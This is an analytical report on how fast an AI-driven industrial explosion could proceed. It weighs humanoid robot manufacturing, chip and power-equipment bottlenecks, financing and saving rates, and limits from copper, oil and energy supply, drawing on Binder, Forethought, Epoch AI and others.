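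Denain and Rivière use wartime production to estimate how fast manufacturers could expand output if demand suddenly became enormous. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, although building that industry still took four years. They conclude from the most comparable cases that a similar shock could cut doubling times to 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. They are unsure whether this is too pessimistic, because robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the comparison, or too optimistic, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

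Building new factories would cause the first delay. With unlimited money, a robot factory might take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. American car makers could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. The number of factories needed seems manageable. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

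Parts are more of a problem, and the scarcest is the precision reducer, a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six. If humanoid makers bought them all, they could build at most 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times current production. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough.

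They imagine the surge in demand starting at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030, production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5–10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. If production then kept doubling every year, the middle range would give roughly 14 to 29 million humanoids by the end of the fourth year, which is consistent with Binder's 20 million. The lower range would give only 4 to 9 million. His robot numbers are therefore possible, but higher than the more cautious evidence supports.

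Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the whole expansion. Robots that helped make reducers and build factories would speed it up, but only after manufacturers had made many of them. If each humanoid replaces about four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, making 3 million a year would add the equivalent of 12 million workers annually, or around 7% of the American workforce. Even the lower range could therefore make a considerable difference to the capital-goods industries if those industries got the robots first.

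### Waiting for chips and power equipment

Robots also need chips. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, while America's share of all chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021. This exposes a weakness in Binder's transition model. It holds trade constant, so all the additional chips have to come from American plants, but the input-output tables don't distinguish the most advanced chips from other electronics.

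The most pessimistic case comes from an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, in the forum post *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the engineer takes to mean AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The argument depends mainly on how long each step of an expansion takes:

- An advanced chip factory takes two to four years to build.
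- Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, take 12 to 18 months from order to delivery. They cost about $300 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.
- A new manufacturing process typically needs one to two years of trial production before enough of the chips work. A single batch can spend months going through thousands of steps, and a change at one step may cause defects hundreds of steps later.

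AI could analyse the defects much faster, but the engineer argues that it would still have to wait for each batch. Humanoid robots wouldn't help much either, because advanced chip factories are already almost fully automated apart from maintenance. The post predicts that AGI would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to about 17–18% over the next two or three years. Capacity would then double about every four years instead of every five.

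The engineer calls this prediction "ultimately a guess". The figures for individual steps are better evidence than the growth rate, but the steps limit growth in different ways. Concrete that takes a month to harden delays a factory by a month, but a company can still build ten factories at once. The supply of equipment limits the number of factories, and that supply depends on how quickly ASML and its suppliers can expand. The post gives good reasons to expect this expansion to be slow for two or three years, but much less evidence about its pace over ten years.

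Binder disagrees that chips would hold back a fully automated economy. In a forum reply posted as djbinder, he argues that chips are only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that it can compensate for long waits by producing more. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, for example, a chip factory that takes three years to start working has to meet demand about six times as high as when construction began. Builders would therefore need to start about six times as much chip capacity as they would if factories worked immediately. If chip factories would otherwise be 1% of new investment, they would take up around 6%, which is expensive but affordable.

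This reply works well for an economy already growing at its maximum rate, but less well for the transition. Unless investors anticipate full automation, nobody will have started building the necessary factories three years before it arrives. For the first few years, the supply of chips will depend mostly on factories that are already operating or under construction. Binder says his transition results make him sceptical of a chip bottleneck, but that he hasn't looked into it in detail.

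The outcome also depends on how much computing a machine worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that eight AI chips can do the work of about 130 people, so replacing 180 million American workers would take roughly 11 million chips. If machine workers needed a hundred times as much computing, it would take 1.1 billion. Simpler chips may be good enough for motors and sensors, and manufacturers could probably expand production of these more easily because making them doesn't require the most advanced lithography machines.

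A third view is that chipmaking will run short of skilled people. In the workshop paper *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that this makes new manufacturing capacity unlikely to provide more than 10^36 computing operations in total by 2034, although they still consider a large expansion plausible. That limit is high enough to run the equivalent of one human brain for about 30 trillion years, at the brain estimate Binder uses. Capable AI could also relieve a shortage of skilled people, though not a shortage of lithography machines.

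Power equipment can also be slow to arrive. A few manufacturers build large gas turbines and transformers to order, and American buyers in the mid-2020s have often waited years for them and for grid connections. Energy is already the slowest industry in Binder's transition model, so long waits there would matter a lot. He finds that the time to the first doubling grows roughly in proportion to the lag. Extending his results to an average lag of two years, the first doubling would take nearly nine years.

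Some companies have avoided the wait by planning ahead. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's account of its conversations with cloud companies, which run large data centres. The cloud companies said they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. TSMC also looked into the supply of turbines and cooling systems and found no problem so far. This is evidence that power equipment isn't the tightest limit for buyers who ordered early, although customers who want more chips have a reason to tell their supplier that chips are the bottleneck.

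A long waiting list also doesn't show that a manufacturer can't expand faster. Building a factory for demand that may disappear is risky, so manufacturers often prefer to let customers wait. Stratechery traces the current chip shortage to TSMC's own capital spending. Manufacturers might invest much more if they were confident that demand would double every year, but the new plants would still take years to open.

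### People working under AI direction

While robots are scarce, AI could raise production by directing people, which Forethought describes as the first stage of an industrial explosion. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just use their phones, and AI would give each of them instructions in real time. It could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories operate, and coordinate large projects by following everyone's progress. None of this requires better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and giving advice.

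Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could increase physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- **More productive workers: 2 times.** They cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. They also note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour.
- **Better-run organisations: 3 times.** The best firms are about three times as productive as the average.
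- **More manual workers: 2 times.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over would move into manual work. They say this could "easily" double output, but give no evidence for the number.

These add up to a factor of 12, which they round to ten. The evidence shows large differences between workers and between firms, but it does not show that instructions from AI could remove them. Some workers are faster because they are stronger or have practised for years. Wages also vary with local living costs, so the range in pay is a poor measure of the range in ability.

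The factor for organisations looks especially high. Binder puts the advantage of top American plants at only about 50%, and expects other plants to close part of the gap. The best firms may also have better products or more valuable brands, which AI can't give to every firm. If they do better partly because they hire the best workers, multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice.

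Doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output unless equipment also doubled. Under the common approximation that output rises with the cube root of capital, twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would raise output about 2.5-fold with the same equipment. Multiplying this by 1.5 for better organisation, instead of 3, gives a total increase of just under fourfold. Night shifts could raise the figure by getting more out of existing machines, at least in factories that now close at night.

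The forum version of Forethought's note suggests that the tenfold increase could happen "within a few years". That is hard to reconcile with Binder's results, in which energy output takes at least 2.4 years to double even when machines can do all the work. Better management can reduce waste, but a tenfold rise in physical output would still need far more steel, fuel and electricity.

A smaller gain could still speed up the transition considerably, particularly if it came in the industries that make capital goods. Former office workers could staff the night shifts that Binder's faster scenario needs until there are enough robots. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the early boom. The Samsung engineer estimates that new technicians in chip factories need eight to ten weeks to learn an entry-level job and two years to qualify fully, although AI instruction could shorten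 both.

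## Whether saving and finance could cover the investment

Someone has to pay for new factories and robots long before they produce much that people can consume. The world already invests about $32 trillion a year, so the money exists, but nearly all of it goes to other things. AI spending by a few American technology companies is the best current evidence of how much private investors will risk on a technology with uncertain returns.

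### What technology companies are spending

In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend at least $640 billion between them on capital during the year. By October they expected to spend $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counts SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, and puts the total at up to $828 billion.

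Forecasts for 2027 are higher. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak* puts the expected total for the same four companies at $1.04 trillion. UBS forecasts $1.4 trillion of AI investment worldwide, up from $1 trillion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*. The table compares these amounts with 2026 GDP, rounded to $32 trillion for the United States.

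| Spending | Amount | Share of world GDP | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| The four and SpaceX, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Four companies, 2027 forecast | $1.04 trillion | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| AI investment worldwide, 2027 forecast | $1.4 trillion | 1.1% | Not comparable |

The last column overstates the burden on the American economy, because the companies also build abroad and import many of their chips.

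Most of the money buys data centres and the equipment inside them. In the third quarter of 2026, Google spent about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and the other 35% on data centres. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of investment, and much of the rest supports its shops and deliveries. Very little of the total buys steelworks, machine-tool factories or humanoid robots. This spending increases the amount of thinking AI can do, which could speed up research, but it does little to build the industries that an industrial explosion would need.

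Until recently, the companies could easily pay for all this from their existing businesses. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft still had a surplus in the latest quarter. The credit rating agency Moody's looked at a slightly different group, which includes the cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave. It found that the group generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, compared with planned spending of more than $800 billion in 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

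The companies are making up the difference with other people's savings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors have become more cautious. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of the fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more.

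These companies are reaching the limit of their own cash, but that cash is a tiny part of world saving, and the four together account for about 2% of the world's investment. At Binder's upper limit, however, an automated sector would receive $16 trillion a year, more than 20 times the $730 billion the four spend. Investors who are already nervous about the current spending would need much better evidence of high returns before they funded that much.

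### Wars, railways and China

A few economies have devoted much larger shares of output to a single purpose or to investment in general. The figures below are rounded and come from American national accounts, World Bank data and economic historians' estimates of railway spending.

| Episode | Share of GDP | What it paid for | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Second World War | About 40% at the peak, 1943–44 | Weapons, military pay and supplies, some factories | New cars, free choice in the shops, most private investment |
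| China since 2000 | 34% in 2000, about 47% in 2011 | Housing, infrastructure, factories | A larger share of output for households |
| Britain, railway boom | About 7% in 1847 | Railways | Other investment, and many shareholders' savings |

The American example shows how much a government can redirect in an emergency. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942, and the government rationed petrol, tyres, meat and sugar. Private investment fell from about 15% of GDP in 1941 to about 4% in 1943. Households saved around a quarter of their after-tax income, partly because there was so little to buy. High interest rates did not cause this saving, since the Federal Reserve held the yield on long-term government bonds at 2.5%. But most of the money went on things that the war used up, so the 40% is a record for mobilisation rather than for building productive capital.

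China's boom is a closer precedent. Household consumption fell from about 47% of GDP in 2000 to about 35% in 2010, but the economy was growing by around 10% a year, so households still consumed more every year. A country can therefore invest nearly half its output without reducing household consumption, provided the investment produces fast growth. China's growth later slowed even though it continued to invest more than 40% of GDP, as one would expect when the supply of machines grows faster than the supply of workers.

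Private investors financed the British railway boom. They paid a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments, many of which fell due in 1847, when the country was also paying for large grain imports after bad harvests. The Bank of England raised its interest rate to 8% that October during a financial panic. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. Even so, the network nearly tripled in length between 1844 and 1850, which shows that a boom can add a lot of physical capital to an economy even when investors lose a great deal of money.

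Binder's simple model of a separate automated sector, with a Von Neumann growth rate of 60% a year and a capital-output ratio of 3, gives estimates of how quickly output would double at these shares. If the world invested 7% of its output in the sector, as Britain did in railways, total output would double in about 5.5 years. At 0.6%, the four technology companies' present share, it would take about 9.5 years. Both estimates assume that machines can already do every job and that the sector can buy what it needs from ordinary firms.

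### Why a high return attracts saving

People save more when saving pays better, but they also have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon. Economists combine the two effects in the Ramsey model, where households choose how much to consume each year so as to be as well off as possible over time. In this model, they are content with their choice when:

r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less people care about consumption for each year they have to wait, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody whose consumption has doubled, and if η is 2, it's worth a quarter as much.

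In a fully automated economy, the return on capital is the Von Neumann growth rate. Putting that in place of r gives the growth people would actually choose:

g = (Von Neumann rate − ρ) / η

Binder uses this formula to allow for consumption. The Von Neumann rates of 0.59 and 0.95 a year, which account for construction lags and costlier mining, fall to actual growth rates of 0.32 and 0.57, with doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years. His results fit an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 10% a year. This discount rate is high, but he argues that a rapidly changing world might have a considerable risk of catastrophe, which would make people less willing to wait.

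The table applies the formula to the lower Von Neumann rate of 0.59, with other values of η and ρ.

| η | ρ | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of net output saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 97% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.32 (Binder) | 2.2 years | 54% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 42% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 3.6 years | 33% |

Estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2, according to Binder, and the average answer in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1.35. Growth remains very fast throughout this range, but it requires people to save far more than they do now. The world saves about 13% of its net output after replacing worn-out capital.

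The Ramsey model may exaggerate how strongly saving would respond, because it treats the world as one household that knows what is coming and can choose any saving rate. When the rate of impatience, ρ, is close to zero, the share of output saved is about 1/η whatever the return, because the stronger incentive to save and the weaker need for it cancel out. High returns therefore increase the saving rate in this model only because people are impatient.

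Interest rates would have to rise with the return on capital, because no investor would lend to a homebuyer at 4% if a robot factory paid 50%. If mortgage rates went from 4% to 20%, annual interest on a $300,000 loan would rise from $12,000 to $60,000. Most families would put off buying a new house, leaving builders free to work on factories. High interest rates can therefore move resources into the automated sector even if total saving doesn't change. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that borrowing by technology companies could already raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

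People who expect to be several times richer in ten years have a reason to borrow and spend now, so interest rates could rise before the new factories are built. Governments and homeowners would then still be paying their debts out of incomes that had not yet grown.

### How soon a robot would pay for itself

At $30 an hour, Binder's $30,000 robot does about $260,000 of work a year and earns back its price in six weeks. It also needs a share of a data centre to run its AI, worth about $14,000 at his prices, which lengthens the payback to about two months. Few ordinary investments pay back nearly this fast, so finance for the first robots should be easy to find once investors believe the robots work.

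But the work is worth $30 an hour only while labour is scarce. As robots multiply, each additional one has less equipment to work with, so employers will pay less for its time. The table shows how the payback changes as robots add to the labour supply, assuming that the amount of other equipment stays the same and that labour starts with two thirds of total income. The table excludes the cost of computing.

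| Total supply of labour | Hourly value, elasticity of 1 | Payback | Hourly value, elasticity of 0.5 | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | $30 | 6 weeks | $30 | 6 weeks |
| 2 times | $24 | 8 weeks | $17 | 11 weeks |
| 5 times | $18 | 10 weeks | $5.50 | 32 weeks |
| 10 times | $14 | 13 weeks | $1.90 | 1.8 years |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is 0.5, the value of a robot's work falls by more than 90% by the time labour is ten times as abundant, but the early decline is modest. Doubling the American labour supply of 180 million would take about 45 million robots. Building them would take more than four years at the rate of 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030.

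If factories and power stations grow along with the robots, the value of labour falls more slowly. It still can't stay at $30 an hour, because investors would keep buying robots until robots earned no more than other kinds of capital. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year with everything reinvested, a robot that loses 15% of its value annually would have to earn 74% of its price, or about $22,000 a year. That is roughly $2.50 an hour before the cost of computing, and it would pay back the robot's price in 16 months. The six-week figure measures how scarce labour is at the start. It can't be turned into a long-run growth rate, which depends on how fast all the other capital can expand.

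The first buyers might not get a six-week payback either. If shortages of parts limited production to 500,000 robots a year, buyers would bid up the price. A buyer satisfied with a one-year payback would pay up to $260,000 per robot. At that price, manufacturers would receive about $115 billion a year more than at $30,000, which they could spend on new factories. Much of the money for the expansion could then come from the profits of robot makers and their suppliers.

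### The transition at different saving rates

Binder tests how much saving affects the first years, when the economy is still building up its capital-goods industries. His main transition model holds consumption at today's level, and investment passes 60% of GDP by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. He accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so he also limits the share of GDP that people save. If a given saving rate would push consumption below today's level, people save less until the economy has grown.

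The results in the table assume that plants run around the clock and that labour costs match his central estimate. As before, energy output represents the size of the economy.

| Saving rate | Years to double, no lag | Years to double, half-year lag | Years to double, one-year lag | Years to quadruple, half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
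| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| 20% | Under 6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Saving more than about 70% of GDP makes almost no difference, because the factories that make machinery can't expand any faster with more money. Lowering the saving rate from 50% to 30% delays the economy's first doubling by about a year and its quadrupling by about two years. A half-year construction lag delays the first doubling by more than this drop in saving does.

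The world already invests about 25% of its GDP, which is between the two lowest rates in the table. If Binder is right about everything else, an automated economy could double within several years without saving a larger share of its output than the world does today. But those savings would have to be used differently. They now pay for houses, shops, roads and the replacement of worn-out equipment, whereas the planner in Binder's model puts them into whatever makes the economy grow fastest.

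Low saving also lets people enjoy some of the growth early. But Binder finds that those who save 60–80% consume as much as low savers within a few years and far more by year eight. Saving more is therefore worthwhile for anyone who can wait and trusts that the gains will arrive.

### How much a planner would invest in AI

The calculations so far start when machines can already do every job. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model that starts earlier and calculates how much to invest in reaching that point. An imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, computing, research on chips and software, and other capital to maximize the present value of everyone's consumption. Investment in computing lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

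A rough calculation shows why such a planner could choose to invest far more than companies do now. If full automation would double world output, reaching it a year sooner would be worth an extra $126 trillion of output, before subtracting the cost of the machines. A 10% chance of gaining that year could justify spending up to $12.6 trillion, about 17 times what the four technology companies will spend in 2026.

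The optimum in *GATE* depends heavily on its assumptions. In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight, knows how much computing it takes to automate each task, and counts every benefit to society, while a company counts only what it can charge for. Two optional additions relax these assumptions. In one, investors revise their beliefs about AI as they see results, and in the other, the planner undervalues research because some of the benefits go to others. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment. The model also simplifies consumer preferences and leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, an omission that may make it understate growth.

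A planner with lower expectations of AI invests much less. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, the best AI investment rate in 2100 is 3.3–3.7% of output, depending on climate policy. If AI is more like a new industrial revolution, the best rate is 5.1–12.7%. Even then, output per person grows by only 4.1% a year in 2100, which is far from an industrial explosion. Present spending of less than 1% of world GDP is well below all of these rates, but they apply to 2100, when both the economy and AI would be very different.

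Both models show that the right amount to invest depends mainly on what AI will be able to do, which investors disagree about. Neither model predicts what investors will do.

### Why investors and voters might hold back

Investors can believe that full automation is coming and still be unwilling to pay for it in advance. A robot factory might cost $10 billion, take two years to build and earn $5 billion a year once AI can control the robots. A company that builds it ahead of time gains $10 billion of early profits if the AI is ready when the factory opens. If the AI never arrives, the company loses its $10 billion, so it should build early only if it thinks the chance of success is above one half. A company that puts the chance at 30% will wait, even if society would benefit from having the factory ready.

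Delays are also costly, because servers that last six years will be nearly worn out if demand arrives five years late. UBS forecasts that AI investment will rise by only 7% in 2028, to $1.5 trillion, which doesn't suggest that investors expect explosive growth.

Building quickly also costs more. Firms pay overtime, compete for the same contractors and put machines into service before workers know how to use them. Economists call these adjustment costs, and *GATE* includes them for both computing and other capital. Suppose the price of new machines rises in proportion to how fast the capital stock grows, so that 10% growth in a year makes them 10% more expensive. Spending that would expand the stock by 60% at normal prices would then expand it by about 42%. The extra cost should fall as builders and suppliers gain experience, so it probably matters most in the first few years.

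Saving would also depend on who received the income. Owners of robots would get a growing share, which would raise saving because rich people tend to save more. But workers who lost their jobs would need support, and voters might demand a large part of the gains immediately. Suppose governments taxed half the return on capital and spent the money on consumption. With a Von Neumann rate of 0.59 and the values of η and ρ that fit Binder's results, growth would fall from 0.32 to 0.13 a year, and the doubling time would rise to more than five years. That would still be several times faster than the world economy has grown in any recent decade.

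Voters can also block projects directly. Key4biz interprets the 2026 American midterm elections as a demand for stricter regulation of data centres and more local say over new ones. A much larger build-out of factories, mines and power stations would probably meet more resistance. A government could prevent an industrial explosion by refusing permits, even if investors were eager to fund it.

### What competition would change

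Competition could overcome much of this reluctance, because a company or country that holds back may lose its position to one that doesn't. Technology companies have kept spending despite negative cash flow and falling share prices. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity wouldn't last that long. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not to a shortage of money.

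A rival also changes the decision about the robot factory. If the first company to open one wins most of the customers, a company that waits loses more than two years of profit. This can lead companies to build more than is profitable for them as a group, as the railway companies did. But each company will expect lower profits if it knows its competitors are building too.

Binder applies the argument to countries as well as firms. In his example, two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second, and after five years over seven times as much. A government that feared a rival's military power would find that gap hard to ignore, and the American experience in the 1940s suggests that people will accept large sacrifices in such circumstances.

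The example leaves out the transition, when saving more than about 70% of GDP doesn't make growth any faster. It also assumes that neither country attacks the other or agrees to slow down. In the first years, a government that restrained investment would therefore lose less than the example suggests, and an agreement between the largest economies might hold. But competition doesn't require the whole world to save more. China already invests more than 40% of its GDP. In Binder's model, with a half-year lag, investing 30% is enough for energy output to double in about five years. If machines could do every job, China's government would mainly have to move investment from housing to the industries that make capital goods.

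## How energy and raw materials raise the capital needed

Miners and drillers use the best deposits they can find first, and a fast-growing economy has to move on to poorer ores and deeper wells sooner. Extracting each tonne of copper or barrel of oil then takes more machinery, which slows growth long before anything runs out. Most of the growth rates given so far assume that this extra machinery isn't needed. Forethought, for example, ignores resource limits for simplicity when it estimates how quickly robots could multiply.

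In the two-industry economy, power plants need two machines for each unit of energy they produce per year. If fuel becomes harder to reach and each unit takes four machines, the fastest growth rate falls from 0.71 a year (1/1.4) to 0.56 (1/1.8). With ten machines per unit, it falls to 0.33. The economy can still get as much energy as it needs, but it has to use more of its machines to supply it.

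*The AI Industrial Explosion* includes the same test on the American input-output tables. With plants running around the clock and labour at Binder's central cost, the rate starts at 0.79 a year. The table shows how the rate changes when extraction needs more capital per unit of output.

| Capital needed for extraction | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas | All mining and drilling |
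|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 20 times | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

More expensive metal ores make little difference to the capital needed, because ores are a small part of what goes into new capital. Oil and gas matter much more, because that industry owns far more equipment than the rest of mining.

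### Copper and its substitutes

Copper ore averaged about 2% metal in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today, so a mine now has to process 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Binder assumes that halving the grade doubles both the rock and the machinery needed per tonne of copper. The doubling applies only to mining and milling, because smelters receive a concentrate of the same quality however poor the ore was.

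Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy twice as large needs about that much again. The table combines Binder's estimates with the total copper each size of economy would need if copper use grew in proportion.

| Size of economy | Copper mined since the beginning | Grade of the next ore | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 1 |
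| 2 times | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is probably too optimistic. An economy ten times its present size would need 7.2 billion more tonnes of copper, but Binder estimates all remaining resources at 5–6 billion, including undiscovered deposits. At that rate, copper would run out when the economy was about eight times its present size. Ore containing less than about 0.2% copper is also difficult to process in conventional mills.

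A more serious obstacle may lie at a copper content of about 0.1%, where the geologist Brian Skinner proposed a "mineralogical barrier" in 1976. In richer rock, copper forms grains of its own minerals, which a mill can separate after crushing the rock. In poorer rock, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the crystals chemically. Binder cites estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

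Manufacturers could avoid much of the problem by using aluminium instead of copper. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors wound with it are only about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper.

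Electricity is the main cost of making aluminium, at about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all 7.2 billion tonnes of copper would take about 3.6 billion tonnes of aluminium. Making that much would use about 54,000 terawatt-hours, somewhat less than two years of the world's present electricity generation. That is a lot of energy, but an economy growing tenfold could supply it. In Forethought's summary, Binder's view is that scarcity of raw materials "isn't a hard barrier", which seems right for electrical wiring.

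Iron is no obstacle, because even the poorest usable ores are about half as rich as the best, and an economy ten times as large would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Lithium is similarly abundant, and an economy of that size would need 1.3 times as much capital per tonne.

Some minor metals are harder to get. Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, occurs in small amounts alongside other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne they wanted, and Binder estimates that capital per tonne would rise sevenfold in an economy ten times as large. Robots could use weaker magnets, but their motors would be heavier. The input-output tables can't show how much this would matter, because they don't separate dysprosium from other ores.

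### Why oil runs short first

Unlike copper, which stays in use for decades, most oil is burned and can't be used again. According to Binder, the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. He estimates that a third of past consumption, or about 500 billion barrels, went into making today's capital. Doubling that capital would therefore take another 500 billion barrels, or 700–1,000 billion including fuel burned for other purposes in the meantime. The remaining oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size.

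That estimate may be too high for a modern economy, because industry used more oil per dollar of output in the past. The world now consumes about 36.5 billion barrels a year, or 0.29 barrels per $1,000 of GDP. If capital goods need 1.5 to 2 times as much oil per dollar as average output, as Binder assumes, making another $440 trillion of capital would take 190–255 billion barrels, about half his figure. Oil would then last until the economy was three to five times its present size.

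The speed of extraction would be a problem even earlier. If the first doubling took four years, these estimates imply that producers would have to pump oil at roughly three to seven times the present rate.

The world has used about 16% of its recoverable natural gas, compared with about half of its oil. Binder doesn't expect gas to reach its limits until the economy is 8 to 10 times as large. Coal could support many more doublings of the economy, and companies can turn it into liquid fuel, but he thinks burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. A rapidly growing economy would therefore need to replace oil early and probably all fossil fuels soon afterwards.

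### Running industry on solar or nuclear power

Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. Total demand for electricity then rises by only 42%. But solar farms and nuclear plants need more capital than the plants they replace, which lowers the maximum growth rate. The table uses cost projections from a US government laboratory for three dates, and each column covers the case where a single source supplies all energy.

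| Costs as of | Solar panels with four-hour batteries | Nuclear | Wind | Solar panels without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 2030 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 2035 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

With fossil fuels, the maximum growth rate is 0.79 per year at today's extraction costs and 0.58 if oil and gas need five times as much capital. Switching to solar power and batteries at 2030 costs lowers the maximum from 0.79 to 0.45 and raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

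Binder's best-known estimates make a smaller allowance for energy and mining, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70 a year before construction lags. With the same lags, the solar economy would grow at about 0.40 a year. If people also consumed as much as in his saving calculation, the rate would be about 0.20 instead of 0.32. The economy would then double every three and a half years and grow about sevenfold in a decade, which is still extraordinary but well short of the 19-fold increase in output over a century.

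Four hours of storage is also too little for an economy that runs around the clock. When a reader of the series objected to the figure, Binder agreed that such a grid would need more. If his results scale proportionally, tripling the storage would lower the maximum rate from 0.45 to roughly 0.25, even before accounting for construction lags. Factories could stop at night instead, but they would then lose the faster growth that comes from using their machines for more hours.

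Existing batteries cover very little of this need. In *Batteries and the Grid*, the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank sceptical of grids that rely on renewables, examines the evening peak of 29 July 2025 on PJM, the grid that serves 13 American states and Washington, DC. Supplying that one hour would have taken 50% more battery storage than the whole country had. This shows how far the United States is from having enough storage, but it's weak evidence about how fast an automated industry could make batteries.

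Most studies of a carbon-free American grid add a source that can run whenever needed, such as nuclear or geothermal power. In Binder's table, nuclear is slightly better than solar with batteries and doesn't need overnight storage. But large reactors take years to build, and the table excludes construction lags.

Better technology could eventually let energy production grow much faster. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that a solar power system built with current technology takes about 1.6 years to produce the equivalent of what goes into making it, while steelworks and machine-tool factories take less than a month. He then designs a system for fast growth, using plastic film that is less than a tenth of a millimetre thick and lasts only a year. This system, including iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days to generate as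 much energy as was used to make it. With factories and construction delays also included, energy production could double in about 16 days.

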